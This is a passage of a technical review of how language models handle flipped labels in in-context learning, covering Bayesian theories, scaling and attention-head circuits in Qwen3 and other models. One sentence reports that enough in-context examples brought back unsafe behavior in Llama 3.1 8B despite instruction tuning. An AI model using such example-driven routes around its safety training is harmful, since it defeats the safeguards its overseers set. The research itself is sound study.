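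Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied reinforcement learning in a setting where they knew exactly how strong the prior should be. They trained small models from scratch on text games in which a key usually opens a chest. The key fails by bad luck 20% of the time. In a share $\nu$ of games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After $k$ failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

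$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, this is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If only one attempt remains, the hammer wins with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so switching is better once $\pi$ exceeds about 44%. A player should therefore try the key twice and then switch.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the probabilities. Afterwards, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. The training made the models more decisive, moving them toward the prior or the evidence depending on which choice earned the reward.

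Reinforcement learning can rarely reward an action that a model almost never tries. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining games, models learned it in none of 90 training runs and became even less likely to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level succeeded. Model size, from 1.3 to 85 million parameters, had no detectable effect on how many successes a run needed.

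If the same holds for flipped labels, reinforcement learning could either strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to follow them. A model that already gives the reversed answer sometimes could learn to give it consistently if rewarded for it. Rewarding only the ordinary answers would be more likely to strengthen the prior. However, these games test how a model responds to its own failures, and nobody has shown that it would respond to contradictory demonstrations in the same way.

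Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tested four public versions of OLMo-3-7B on single decisions from the game, from the base model through instruction tuning and preference training to the final release. Training after pretraining made the model more likely to switch tools after a failure, the opposite of what Flan-PaLM's results might suggest. The final version switched after one failure 95% of the time when its prior about the tool was weak and 74% of the time when it was strong. Part of this difference existed before any failure, when the model was already less likely to abandon a strongly preferred tool.

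## Which theories explain why size would matter?

After symbol tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model followed flipped labels almost as well as a 540-billion-parameter one, so size is not the only factor. But among base models with similar training, larger ones usually followed flipped labels more often, and Wei and colleagues left open why. Several theories treat in-context learning as weighing demonstrations against prior knowledge. These theories describe an override well, but most have no term for size. Shi and colleagues built a theory around size, but the models in it have no prior that demonstrations could override.

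### Demonstrations as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the way a model learns to predict text. They suppose that every document in the pretraining data has a hidden "concept" that shapes all its sentences. In a collection of short biographies, for example, a nationality tends to follow a name. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. When it receives a prompt with demonstrations, it does the same thing and infers what the demonstrations have in common:

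$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int P(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\, P(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

Each possible concept $\theta$ gives a prediction, which is weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. Xie and colleagues prove that as demonstrations are added, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to that of the right one. This requires each demonstration to carry enough information to make up for the difference between a string of unconnected examples and ordinary text.

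With flipped labels, the two main candidates are the ordinary mapping and the flipped one. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds in favor of the flipped mapping after $n$ demonstrations:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{flipped} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid \text{prompt})} = \ln \frac{P(\text{flipped})}{P(\text{ordinary})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{flipped})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{ordinary})}$$

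The first term on the right is the prior, which is negative because the ordinary mapping starts out more probable. Each demonstration then adds some evidence through its label alone, because the reviews are equally likely under both mappings. Xie and colleagues also prove that longer examples can improve in-context learning, but the extra words in a longer review would not help distinguish these two mappings.

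Suppose the prior odds are 100 to 1 against the flipped mapping, or −4.6 in log-odds. The model needs 16 demonstrations to favor the flipped mapping if each adds 0.3 nats, since $16 \times 0.3 = 4.8$, but 5 if each adds 1 nat. The table gives the probability of the flipped mapping in each case.

| Flipped demonstrations | 0.3 nats each | 1 nat each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 3% | 35% |
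| 5 | 4% | 60% |
| 8 | 10% | 97% |
| 16 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 32 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A model that gains 1 nat from each demonstration would need only 10 demonstrations even if its prior odds against the flipped mapping were 10,000 to 1. It would need as many as the model that gains 0.3 nats from each only if its prior odds exceeded 3 million to 1.

The evidence from each demonstration depends on how well the model does the task. If it assigns probability $q$ to the ordinary label under the ordinary mapping, and to the flipped label under the flipped mapping, each flipped demonstration adds $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ nats of evidence for the flipped mapping. This is 0.3 nats when $q$ is 57% and 1 nat when $q$ is 73%. A larger model that is better at telling praise from complaint would therefore get more evidence from the same demonstrations, which is one way size could matter.

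Real models change their answers much less readily than this calculation implies. In Krishna Kumar's tests, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B labeled 91.9% of film reviews correctly with normal demonstrations. If $q$ were also 91.9%, eight flipped demonstrations would add about 19 nats. Yet the model gave the flipped label to only 62.6% of the reviews. Either its prior odds were in the hundreds of millions to 1, or it gave the demonstrations much less weight than an ideal reader would.

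### Does the reversed mapping have to be familiar?

Xie and colleagues' theorem applies only if the concept behind the demonstrations occurs in the pretraining data. If the flipped mapping had a prior probability of zero, no number of demonstrations could make a model adopt it. Xie and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained on artificial text from five random processes. The models learned in context when the prompt came from one of the five, but failed when it came from a new one.

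Text that consistently uses "negative" to mean praise must be rare, though irony, codes and word games are similar. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by combining familiar parts. With flipped labels, the model could combine two familiar tasks, judging the sentiment and swapping two words.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) presents a theory in which a model can learn a mapping that is not on a fixed list. Pretraining tasks form groups of similar tasks, and demonstrations change both how probable each group is and the model's estimate of the task within each group. A few demonstrations mainly pick out a familiar group, but as their number grows, the change within groups becomes the main effect and the model learns the mapping it is shown.

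A one-dimensional case shows how the shift can produce an override. Let the label be $y = wx$, where $w = 1$ is the ordinary rule and $w = -1$ the reversed one. Suppose $w$ has an average of 1 and a variance of $\sigma_w^2$ in the pretraining data, and the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma_y^2$. After $k$ reversed demonstrations with inputs of 1 or −1, the standard Bayesian estimate is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sigma_y^2 - k\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_y^2 + k\sigma_w^2}$$

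The estimate becomes negative once $k$ is greater than $\sigma_y^2/\sigma_w^2$. If the noise variance is 1 and the variance of $w$ is 0.05, this happens after 20 demonstrations, even though no group of reversed tasks exists.

The theory could also explain why a few flipped demonstrations can raise accuracy. The inputs help identify the task group, so a prompt full of film reviews suggests ordinary sentiment classification whatever the labels are. Lin and Lee predict that demonstrations with wrong labels can help at first but start to lower accuracy as more are added. They report this pattern in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4.

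Neither theory includes model size. Xie and colleagues assume that the model matches the pretraining distribution exactly, and Lin and Lee assume optimal training on unlimited data. Under either assumption, two models would give the same answers however many parameters they had. Size can therefore matter only because real models don't fully meet these assumptions.

### A formula with diminishing returns

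*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* adapts the Bayesian account to the slower learning of real models. Its formula for the log-odds of the demonstrated behavior is

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of demonstrations, $b$ is the prior log-odds, and $\gamma$ is the evidence from the first demonstration. The term $am$ is the effect of activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to push its answers in one direction. $m$ is the strength of the push, and $a$ is its effect per unit of strength.

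In plain Bayesian updating, $\alpha$ is zero and every demonstration counts equally. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each one adds less than the one before. This correction does not follow from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues chose its form because earlier work had found that predictions improve as a power of the number of examples.

Without steering, the model favors the flipped labels once $N$ passes

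$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The table applies this to the earlier example, with prior odds of 100 to 1. The values of $\alpha$ are only illustrations.

| $\alpha$ | Demonstrations needed, $\gamma = 0.3$ | Demonstrations needed, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Bayes) | 16 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 236 | 22 |

Diminishing returns greatly increase the effect of a difference in $\gamma$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a model that gets about three times as much evidence from the first demonstration needs about a tenth as many demonstrations in total.

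Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on financial news with changed labels. On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.96. This is a close fit, but the test was fairly easy. They used 29 steering strengths and left out two or three neighboring ones at a time, so the held-out learning curves lay among or next to curves used for fitting. They did not test whether the formula predicts the effect of a longer prompt or a different model size. They also fitted it to averages over many prompts, so it describes typical behavior rather than the response to each prompt.

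The formula has no upper limit on the log-odds, so with enough demonstrations the model should become almost certain of the flipped label. Kossen and colleagues found that predictions leveled off before reaching that level of certainty. The formula could still fit their finding if $\alpha$ were close to 1, because further demonstrations would then add almost nothing.

### Which term would size have to change?

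A larger model can flip its answers sooner only if it has a weaker prior ($b$ closer to zero), gains more evidence from each demonstration (a higher $\gamma$), or has returns that diminish more slowly (a lower $\alpha$). If larger models know more about what label words mean, a weaker prior is the least likely explanation, and size would have to act mainly through the evidence the model gains from demonstrations.

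LLaMA-3.1-70B adopted personas after fewer examples than smaller models did, but this alone doesn't show which term is responsible. Researchers could separate the terms by measuring the log-odds with no demonstrations, which gives $b$ directly, and then estimating $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ from how the log-odds rise as demonstrations are added. Doing this with flipped labels on several models from one family would directly test the Bayesian explanation.

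Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, came close to such a test with artificial data. In the case of two competing tasks, their formula amounts to

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = \ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + K n \ln\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated task and its rival, and $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities that each gives to a demonstration. The coefficient $K$ measures how efficiently a model uses the $n$ demonstrations.

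They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers (about 8 to 114 million parameters) on text from five random processes. Every model used about the same amount of computation. The processes were equally common in the training text, so their true priors were equal, and the fitted priors were roughly equal too. Longer examples raised $K$, especially in the larger models. Models with only one or two layers did not learn in context.

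So in these models, size affected how well the model used evidence, while the priors stayed about the same. Such a change could explain the flipped-label results. But none of the five tasks started with an advantage over the others, so there was no strong prior to override. The larger models also gained most from longer examples, which add information to the input, whereas the information in flipped labels is in how inputs and labels are paired.

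A good fit also doesn't prove that models use Bayesian inference. On the artificial data, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest of a learning curve from its first 5% better than the three alternatives did. But on seven public models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, a logistic curve fitted slightly better on average. Arora and colleagues conclude only that the behavior is compatible with a Bayesian account.

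Their method also suggests how instruction tuning might affect a model's response to flipped labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behavior, but enough examples still brought the behavior back. If the same holds for flipped labels, Flan-PaLM might have followed them had Wei and colleagues given it more than 16 demonstrations per class.

The small models of Xie and colleagues offer weaker evidence about size. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out text, 1.33, but the larger one was more accurate in context (84.7% against 81.2%), so size might help in a way that the loss doesn't measure. However, the margins of error were 3 and 7 points, and the two models did equally well on another version of the data. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 95.8% with only 28 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the larger transformer.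 Xie and colleagues left the effect of scale as an open question.

### Larger models that use more features

Shi and colleagues include model size in their theory. They propose that a small model uses only the most important features of its input, while a large one also uses less important ones and so picks up more noise. They prove this for two simplified kinds of model.

In their linear setting, an input $x$ is a list of numbers and its label is a weighted sum of them, $y = w \cdot x$. Every task has its own weights $w$. The model is a single layer of linear attention, and with $M$ demonstrations its prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

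$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^\top U x_q$$

The model learns the matrix $U$ in pretraining. It weights each demonstration's label by $x_i^\top U x_q$, which measures how similar the demonstration is to the new input. The rank of $U$ is the number of independent directions along which the model can compare inputs. Shi and colleagues use this rank, $r$, to represent the model's size.

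They then work out the best possible $U$ for each rank. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their main directions, and let $N$ be the number of examples in each pretraining prompt. The best model gives direction $i$ the weight

$$v_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_i + \sum_j \lambda_j} & \text{if } i \le r \\ 0 & \text{if } i > r \end{cases}$$

A model of rank 4 therefore uses only the four directions in which inputs vary most. A model of rank 12 treats those four the same way and also uses eight more.

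Now suppose that only the first $r$ directions matter for a task, and that random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ affects the labels of the demonstrations. If the pretraining prompts were long, the extra loss of a larger model with rank $r'$ is approximately

$$L_{r'} - L_r \approx \frac{r' - r}{M}\,(S + \sigma^2)$$

where $S$ is the variance of the true labels, or the signal. With 16 demonstrations, ranks of 4 and 12, and a signal of 1, the extra loss is $\frac{8}{16} \times 1 = 0.5$ without label noise. If the noise variance is also 1, the extra loss doubles to 1.0. There is a loss even without label noise because a small sample contains accidental correlations along the eight useless directions.

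In this special case the larger model is worse even with correct labels, which is the opposite of what happens in the experiments. A more general theorem allows some of the signal to lie in directions that the small model misses. If $C$ is the part of the signal that a model covers and $R$ is the rest, its loss is approximately

$$L_r \approx R + \frac{(r+1)\,C + r R + r\sigma^2}{M}$$

Suppose the first four directions contain 40% of the signal and the next eight contain the other 60%. With 16 demonstrations and a total signal of 1, the losses are as follows.

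| Noise variance | Rank 4 | Rank 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

The larger model does better with clean labels and worse with noisy ones, which resembles the pattern in the Llama experiments. Both models do poorly here, since always predicting zero would give a loss of 1.

### More attention heads

The second setting is nonlinear. Each input has $d$ hidden features with values of 1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them, so it is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The model has to infer from the demonstrations which two features determine the label. In most pretraining tasks, both belong to a small set of $k$ important features.

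The model now has several attention heads, which compare inputs in different ways, and the number of heads represents its size. If $k = 2^{\nu_1}$ and $d = 2^{\nu_2}$, the best model with $2(\nu_1+1)$ heads handles only tasks about the important features, while the best model with $2(\nu_2+1)$ heads handles all the tasks. Apart from a scaling factor, the smaller model's heads are a subset of the larger model's.

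On a task that depends on important features, both models capture the signal fully, but the larger one also responds to more of the random variation in the demonstrations. The ratio of the smaller model's noise to the larger model's is $(\nu_1+1)/(\nu_2+1)$. If two of eight features are important, the smaller model has 4 heads and the larger has 8, so the smaller one picks up half as much noise.

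### What happens when every label is reversed?

These theorems are about random noise in the labels, but in a fully flipped prompt every label is wrong in the same way. Shi and colleagues do not work out this case, so the following derivation from their formulas is not in their paper.

In the linear model, the prediction is a sum in which every term contains one label $y_i$. Changing the sign of every label changes the sign of every term:

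$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} (-y_i)\, x_i^\top U x_q = -\hat{y}$$

This is true for any matrix $U$, so models of every rank reverse all their predictions. A small model would follow flipped labels as completely as a large one because neither has a prior in favor of either mapping. In pretraining, the weights $w$ are as likely to be positive as negative, so a task and its reverse are equally common.

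A larger model can still get a higher loss when researchers score its reversed predictions against the true labels. Without noise, in the example with 40% and 60% of the signal, the losses after a full reversal would be about 2.5 at rank 4 and 4.8 at rank 12. Both models have a flip score of 1, and the larger model's performance drops more only because it was better at the task to begin with.

The model with several heads does the opposite. Its output is

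$$g = \sum_i a_i\, \max(0, z_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the result of head $i$, which changes sign when all the labels do, and $a_i$ is 1 or −1. In the best solution, the heads come in pairs with the same $a_i$ and opposite values of $z_i$. Each pair therefore contributes

$$a_i\left[\max(0, z_i) + \max(0, -z_i)\right] = a_i\,|z_i|$$

An absolute value stays the same when $z_i$ changes sign, so reversing every label appears to leave the output unchanged. The smaller model consists of complete pairs too, so this holds at both sizes. With two important features $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ and enough demonstrations for the noise to average out, the smaller model computes

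$$g = \frac{|\phi_1 + \phi_2| - |\phi_1 - \phi_2|}{2} = \phi_1\phi_2$$

The model uses the demonstrations to identify which features matter, but not to determine whether the label is the product of those features or the reverse of that product. This makes sense because the reversed rule never occurs in its pretraining.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, all labels reversed | reverses every answer | reverses every answer |
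| Model with several heads, all labels reversed | keeps every answer | keeps every answer |
| Language models in the 2023 experiment | mostly keep the ordinary answers | mostly reverse their answers |

So neither setting explains why size would determine whether a model follows a fully flipped prompt. The theory applies better when only some labels are flipped. If a share $p$ of the labels is flipped at random, the average label is multiplied by $1 - 2p$, and the variance of the random part is proportional to $4p(1-p)$. This noise is greatest when half the labels are flipped and disappears when all of them are, but the large and small models in the 2023 experiment differed most when every label was flipped.

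The theory predicts that larger models are more sensitive to random labels, which could help explain why Pan and colleagues found that accuracy with such labels hardly rose with model size. Shi and colleagues write that their analysis does not easily extend to real transformers, which have many layers and a more complicated design.

### Depth could have the opposite effect

A fuller theory would need both a prior in favor of the ordinary mapping and a term for size. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes both but reaches the opposite conclusion about size. In its theory, tasks vary around an average rule that the model learns in pretraining, and the model's size is its number of layers. Each layer performs one step of gradient descent, adjusting the current rule slightly to fit the demonstrations better.

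Deeper versions of the theoretical model are less affected by repeated copies of one demonstration that closely resembles the new input but has the opposite label, because they take finer steps. Real models behaved similarly when Li and colleagues repeated the sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" and then asked for Nadal's best sport. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, changed its answer from tennis to basketball after 2 repetitions. GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers, needed 8, and GPT-2 Large, with 36, needed 11.

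This doesn't contradict the flipped-label results, because a repeated sentence is not a consistent rule. The repeated sentence is true, and it gives no reason to think that Nadal's best sport is basketball. A model that answers "basketball" may be copying a frequent word, as the small models in Liu's experiment copied the label "cat". Ignoring the repetition and following a reversed rule could both be signs of a better model.

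A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that depth could also help a model to follow flipped labels. Suppose a model starts with the ordinary rule, $w = 1$, while the demonstrations fit the reversed rule, $w = -1$. If every layer closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the rule after $L$ layers is

$$w_L = 2 \times 0.9^L - 1$$

This becomes negative at the seventh layer, so a model with 12 layers would follow the flipped labels and one with 6 would not. But the deeper model has this advantage only if the step size stays fixed. In the theory of Li and colleagues, the best step size changes with depth, and a deeper model that takes smaller steps need not move further from its prior. The effect of size therefore depends on which part of the model grows. The larger GPT-2 models have more layers, wider layers and more heads, so comparing them can't separate these effects.

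## What changes inside a model as it grows?

If larger models have stronger priors and still follow flipped labels more often, they must either learn more from the demonstrations or suppress the prior. Researchers can look for both changes by testing the parts of a model that process the demonstrations. In the most detailed study, a November 2026 paper, Gao and Gao found the same kinds of parts in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models differed mainly in how strongly those parts acted.

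### Attention heads and how to test them

A transformer processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in total.

An attention head compares the current token with a "key" at each earlier token to determine how much attention that earlier token gets. The head then collects a "value" from each token in proportion to the attention.

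Researchers can test what an attention head does by removing it, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average over many prompts. If the margin in favor of the right label falls, the head was helping. But removing a head that matters can have little effect when other heads do the same thing.

Researchers can also run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail and copy the activity of some part of the model from one run into the other. If the answer changes as though the detail had changed, that activity carries information about the detail. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, copied activity between a prompt in which Tim plays basketball and one in which Tim plays tennis. The model switched to the sport from the other prompt in 62% of cases, and less often when its prior was strong.

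Earlier work focused on induction heads, which find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that these heads account for most in-context learning, but had strong causal evidence only for small models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the effect of removing heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing heads that carry a compact description of the task reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Neither study explains why size would affect how a model responds to flipped labels in particular.

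### Wrong labels take effect in the later layers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts with up to 40 demonstrations whose labels followed a consistent wrong rule, as in a flipped-label test. They then got a provisional answer from each layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activity.

In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong labels. The two accuracies began to diverge between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With wrong labels, accuracy then declined toward the final layer, so switching off the later layers raised it. The table gives averages over 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

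| Model | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers off | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 54.2% | 53.7% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 65.5% | 64.0% | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 61.7% | 62.2% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

Only GPT-J gained much more than the margin of error. With its late layers off, it was still 16 points less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones, compared with 28 points in the full model, so more than half of the effect was already present in the middle layers.

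Switching off only the attention heads in the late layers helped GPT-J almost as much as switching off those layers entirely. Halawi and colleagues then used a toy task to find five heads that attended to the labels of similar examples and made those labels more likely. Removing these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels by an average of 38.9% on the real datasets, with little loss of accuracy on correct labels.

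The middle layers seem to hold an answer based on the meaning of the label words. On film reviews, GPT-J's provisional answers in these layers were better than chance when the wrong labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were "A" and "B". The right answer disappears in later layers because the model follows the demonstrations, which counts as an override in a flipped-label test.

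Later studies found similar patterns in smaller models:

- Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, put one false example among several correct ones, in tasks where the model had to infer a rule. Models represented both the true and the false rule in their early and middle layers, and only late layers strongly predicted an answer.
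- Liu found that Llama-3.2-1B's middle layers gave the right answer nearly 100% of the time despite uniform wrong labels, and its late layers gave it 0% of the time. However, the figure also fell to 49% when the labels were balanced, so wrong labels can't explain the whole drop.

Halawi and colleagues saw the late decline in four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and model size had no clear effect on it. This finding is about where in a model the wrong labels take effect, so a larger model could still follow them more strongly.

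### How a model looks up a label

Gao and Gao traced the whole process for prompts with two classes and labels such as "foo" and "bar". They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and checked the results in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In their account, the model treats the demonstrations as a small lookup table:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. If "foo" follows a compliment, the model's activity at "foo" comes to represent both the label and the class "compliment".
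2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare this class with the classes stored at the labels. They attend most to the labels that match and copy them.
4. Later heads and MLPs turn the copied information into a probability for each label.

Transplants support the idea that the label and the class are stored separately. When Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 nats, and keys at the same positions and layers accounted for 2.35 of those. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class made almost no difference.

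Removing twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02 nats. Removing any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09 nats. The margin depends on many readers partly because no head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads.

The lookup also works only if the model already represents the class. For example, twelve demonstrations were not enough to teach models to sort words by their third letter. Wei and colleagues similarly found that even large models can't learn the labels when random words replace meaningful inputs.

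### Gates and brakes

If every label in a prompt is different, the readers put most of their attention on the first token and copy little useful information. If a label occurs twice, a signal that Gao and Gao call the gate moves the readers' attention to the labels. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% of the time with two, and 96% of the time with six.

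To find out why a gate would develop, Gao and Gao trained transformers with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. A gate formed only when copying unrepeated labels was a mistake in the training data. A flipped-label test with many demonstrations repeats both labels, so the gate should be open in models of any size.

"Brake" heads make certain answers less likely. In Qwen3-4B, 24 of them lower the probability of the label that came last in the prompt. Removing them nearly tripled the margin, but it also made the model favor that label. Gao and Gao also use the term for heads that reduce the influence of word meaning, and these are the ones that matter for flipped labels.

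### Separating the demonstrations from the words

Gao and Gao measured the influence of word meaning using prompts about four simple distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, questions or statements, and good or bad sentiment. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations. One version used the natural words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", and another swapped the two labels.

A positive margin here favors the label that the demonstrations support. Let $R$ be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows the meaning of the words. With natural labels the two work together, and with flipped labels they oppose each other:

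$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{flipped}} = R - P$$

Adding and subtracting the two margins gives

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}$$

Qwen3-8B had an average margin of 6.74 nats with natural labels and 1.05 with flipped ones. So $R$ is $(6.74 + 1.05)/2$, or about 3.90 nats, and $P$ is $(6.74 - 1.05)/2$, or about 2.85. The demonstrations outweighed the words, so on average the model favored the flipped label.

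The two parts seem to depend on different components. Gao and Gao identified 189 attention heads in Qwen3-4B that were enough to preserve almost all of $R$ when the output of every other head was replaced at the end of the prompt. A random set of the same size preserved none of it. Much of $P$ depended on MLPs outside this circuit. Removing those MLPs caused a loss of 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 with invented symbols.

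The formula assumes that the demonstrations contribute equally in both versions of the prompt. Suppose they add 5 nats with natural labels but only 3 with flipped ones, and the meaning of the words contributes 2 nats. The margins would be $5 + 2 = 7$ and $3 - 2 = 1$, giving $R = 4$ and $P = 3$, so $P$ would overstate the effect of meaning. This could happen, since Kossen and colleagues found that models learn flipped labels more slowly than natural ones.

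### Four sizes of Qwen3

Gao and Gao repeated the measurements on base models of four sizes and removed the heads in the upper part of each model one at a time. In this test, a head is a reader if removing it clearly lowers the margin and a brake if removing it clearly raises the margin. A brake on word meaning is one whose removal raises $P$. The table gives the sum of the heads' individual effects for each kind, in nats, with the number of heads in parentheses.

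| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| $R$, from the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| $P$, from word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| $P/R$ | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Readers | −2.08 (70 heads) | −2.60 (48 heads) | −4.69 (89 heads) | −5.94 (103 heads) |
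| All brakes | +0.82 (13 heads) | +1.21 (13 heads) | +3.76 (56 heads) | +3.27 (32 heads) |
| Brakes on word meaning | +1.73 (23 heads) | +2.06 (24 heads) | +3.61 (54 heads) | +4.03 (74 heads) |

The larger models follow flipped labels even though their priors are stronger. $P$ grew at every step, as one would expect if larger models know more about what the label words mean, but $R$ grew more. In the smallest model the two almost cancel out, and in the largest $R$ is about a third larger than $P$.

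This supports the idea that size has its effect by changing the evidence a model gets from demonstrations. The margins with invented labels also support it, since those labels have no prior meaning to conflict with the demonstrations. With symbols such as "foo" and "bar", the margin rose from 0.32 nats in the smallest model to 2.43 in the largest.

### Do larger models hold their priors back?

Gao and Gao argue that the parts of the model that limit the influence of word meaning also help larger models follow flipped labels. The total effect of these parts rose with each increase in model size, from 1.73 to 4.03 nats, and so did the flipped-label margin.

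However, the readers' total effect also increased at every size. Calculated from the table, the correlation with the flipped-label margin is 0.93 for the readers and 0.88 for the brakes on word meaning. With only four models, neither correlation establishes causation.

The effect of these brakes doesn't grow closely in step with the flipped-label margin either. Between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the effect grew by 1.55 nats, but the margin rose by only 0.21. Between 4 and 8 billion, the effect grew by 0.42 nats and the margin rose by 0.70. The two larger models also have more heads, so Gao and Gao tested 640 in each of them and 288 in each of the two smaller ones. Brakes on word meaning made up about 12% of the tested heads in the largest model and 8% in the other three.

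One result even suggests the opposite. In SmolLM3 and Llama, removing a group of suppressive late attention heads raised the flipped-label margin by 0.4 nats. These heads may have been suppressing the demonstrated label as well as word meaning. A direct test would be to remove all the heads that suppress word meaning from Qwen3-8B at once and check whether the model returns to the ordinary labels.

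Gao and Gao recorded their predictions before the size tests, and several failed. They expected the total effect of all brakes to rise steadily with model size, but it fell between 4 and 8 billion parameters. They also expected Qwen3-1.7B to have a negative margin with flipped labels, but the margin was slightly positive, though too close to zero to be sure of its sign. Adding the gate signal to prompts with unrepeated labels helped three of the models but did not reliably help the 4-billion-parameter one. The gate's strength showed no steady trend with size, so it probably doesn't explain the change.

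An older proposal offers a different explanation for the effect of size. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, found that when a model combines a sentence with its label, the label's meaning strengthens matching information and weakens conflicting information. They suggest that larger models have more room to keep the sentence and label apart, so a wrong label interferes less with what the model stores about the sentence. This would make the demonstrations more effective and could contribute to the growth of $R$, but Cho and colleagues offer this explanation only as an inference.

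### The same circuit after instruction tuning

Gao and Gao also tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, using the heads they had identified in the base model.

| Qwen3-4B | $R$ | $P$ | $P/R$ | Flipped-label margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Instruction-tuned | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Both parts of the margin grew to about 2.5 times their former size. Gao and Gao had expected only $P$ to grow. The same 189 heads still carried 79% of $R$, so training had mostly kept the circuit and strengthened it.

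If training multiplied every margin by 2.5, the model would become more confident but give the same answers. Here, training changed the balance between demonstrations and word meaning very little, whereas instruction tuning pushed Flan-PaLM back toward the ordinary labels. The effect of such training evidently varies between models.

### Is there a threshold?

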